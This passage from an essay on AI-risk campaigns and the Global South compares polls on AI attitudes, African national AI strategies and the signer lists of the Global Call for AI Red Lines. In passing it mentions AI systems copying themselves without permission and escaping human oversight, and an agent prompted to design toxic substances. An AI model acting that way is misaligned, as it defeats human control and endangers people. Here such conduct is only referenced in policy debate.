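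"Significant threat" doesn't mean extinction, and people in the same poll worried most about job losses (81%) and AI-driven cyberattacks (80%). Extinction isn't most Westerners' main worry either. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that only 9% to 16% of people, depending on the country, put AI or robots among the three most likely causes of human extinction. When *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, well behind jobs and children.

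The contrast with the 70% of American voters who agreed with the 2023 sentence comes mostly from the wording. People will more readily agree that someone should reduce a terrible risk than name it ahead of nuclear war. A fair comparison between Kenya and Canada would require asking the same question in both countries. Nobody seems to have put the 2023 sentence to national samples across Africa or Latin America. Doing so would cost little and would answer the objection better than any count of signers.

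**People in developing countries are generally more optimistic about AI.** In the poll reported by GZERO Media, Nigerians had the highest net expectation that AI would improve society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. The United States and Canada were the most negative. Nearly 80% of young people surveyed in ten African and South Asian countries expected AI to improve their education, according to Stuff. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found distrust almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries.

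Optimism about AI is compatible with fear of catastrophe, since a parent can expect AI to help her children at school and still want it kept away from nuclear weapons. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies are more likely than those in advanced ones to think existing regulation and safeguards are adequate. This is harder than optimism to reconcile with the Global Call. It also seems at odds with the support for more governance in The Elders' poll, though a person may approve of her own country's rules and also want international ones.

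Stanford HAI reported that nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country surveyed, while excitement rose by only two points. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) groups young people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya with worried young Americans, and finds far less concern in China. On that evidence, a coalition based on shared anxiety would link Americans with people in the Global South more readily than with people in China.

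### What African governments and researchers say

The priorities of African governments come closer to confirming the charge than public opinion does. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 official statements from ten African countries and the African Union, and the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. Every government emphasised development. When they discussed safety, they usually meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or jobs, and said little about increasingly capable frontier systems.

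The ratings that Iluobe and Selvan gave the thirteen national strategies allow a rough comparison with the Global Call's lists of individuals:

| Attention to safety in the strategy | Countries | Signers of the Global Call |
|---|---|---|
| High, medium-high or medium | Nigeria, Morocco, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa | 13 |
| Low | Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin, Mauritania | 1 |

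The pattern may reflect Nigeria's size and the campaign's contacts rather than how seriously governments take safety. Seven of the 13 signers are in Nigeria, a very large country with an active group of digital-rights organisations. French is the main language of government in several of the low-rated countries, and the campaign had very few signers anywhere in French-speaking Africa. Better contacts in Abidjan might have added signers there without any change in government policy.

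One reading of the strategies is that governments turn to AI safety only after people have electricity and clinics. Iluobe and Selvan find this partly right but incomplete, because disinformation and intrusive surveillance have already arrived, and because technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent. They want African governments to pay more attention to frontier risks. They are not neutral observers, as they thank participants at a London conference on effective altruism, a movement with close ties to the AI safety field.

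Some researchers from the region already worry about these risks. At the September 2025 webinar, Darlington Akogo of the Ghanaian company minoHealth AI described prompting an AI agent to design toxic substances without safety guardrails. He said someone could already use the technology to make agents "that none of us are prepared for". Abungu makes the case at greater length in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, though writing from Cambridge and for a Canadian think tank.

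However, the same phrase can mean different things. Segun and colleagues have a heading on "loss of control", under which they discuss autonomous drones, private military contractors and armed groups that might hijack AI weapons in the Sahel. The heading sounds like the Western worry about AI systems that escape human oversight, but counting such headings as support for the 2023 statement would overstate the agreement.

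*Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) notes that most of the literature on fears about AI reflects Western views. The shortage of published concern about extinction from Africa and South Asia is therefore poor evidence that nobody there is worried.

### How good are the replies?

The simplest reply is that an argument's truth doesn't depend on who signs it. This is correct about the size of the risk.

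Both statements rely more on their signers' names than on argument. The organisers offered those names as evidence, so they can't dismiss questions about them as irrelevant. The reply also doesn't justify the word "priority", because a government that puts extinction risk ahead of malaria is making a choice about values, which expertise in machine learning doesn't settle.

A second reply is that the few states able to build frontier AI have to be persuaded first. This is the best defence of IDAIS, and a reasonable one for 2023. A treaty signed by Kenya and Peru would do little if the United States and China ignored it.

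The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* partly rejects this reasoning. Its website cites the 1997 ban on landmines and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons as binding agreements that middle powers and civil society achieved without the largest military powers. If that is the model, the call needs far more support from the Global South than it has. The nuclear example also shows the model's limits, because no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

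The reply is weakest on rules about how people use AI. Only a few companies could train a system that copies itself without permission, but any police force can buy facial recognition software. Rules about surveillance or election manipulation need the agreement of governments that will never build a frontier model.

Defenders also say that critics needlessly set present and future harms against each other. Inkstick's *Pitting existential risks against near term AI risks is a false dichotomy* proposes taking both to the UN and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Orembo partly shares this view, since she calls the frontier risks legitimate concerns that deserve serious attention. Some remedies, such as an African institute able to test imported systems, would help with both kinds of harm.

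Money and staff are still limited. Singh and Vale argue that the agenda affects which problems researchers can afford to study, and it must also affect which problems a ministry with three people working on technology can take on. Kenya is the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes. If Kenya's few specialists spend a year on tests for bioweapons, they have less time for medical translation, even if both are worth doing.

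The few Southern signatures could be tokenism or a beginning. Every coalition starts with a few people, and it would be insulting to call Ressa, Adams and Garcia tokens, since all three have worked on these questions outside the campaign. But if this is a beginning, Southern participation should grow. The share of new signers from the Global South fell as the Global Call's list grew, and the organisers have named no Southern co-author of the text.

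The African Observatory on Responsible AI suggests practical ways to get beyond "symbolic inclusion", including travel money, meetings in African cities and public reports on whose input shaped the final decisions. The reports would be the most revealing, because if the organisers published one for their next draft, readers could see whether a group in Lagos or Kathmandu had changed a red line or only signed the document.
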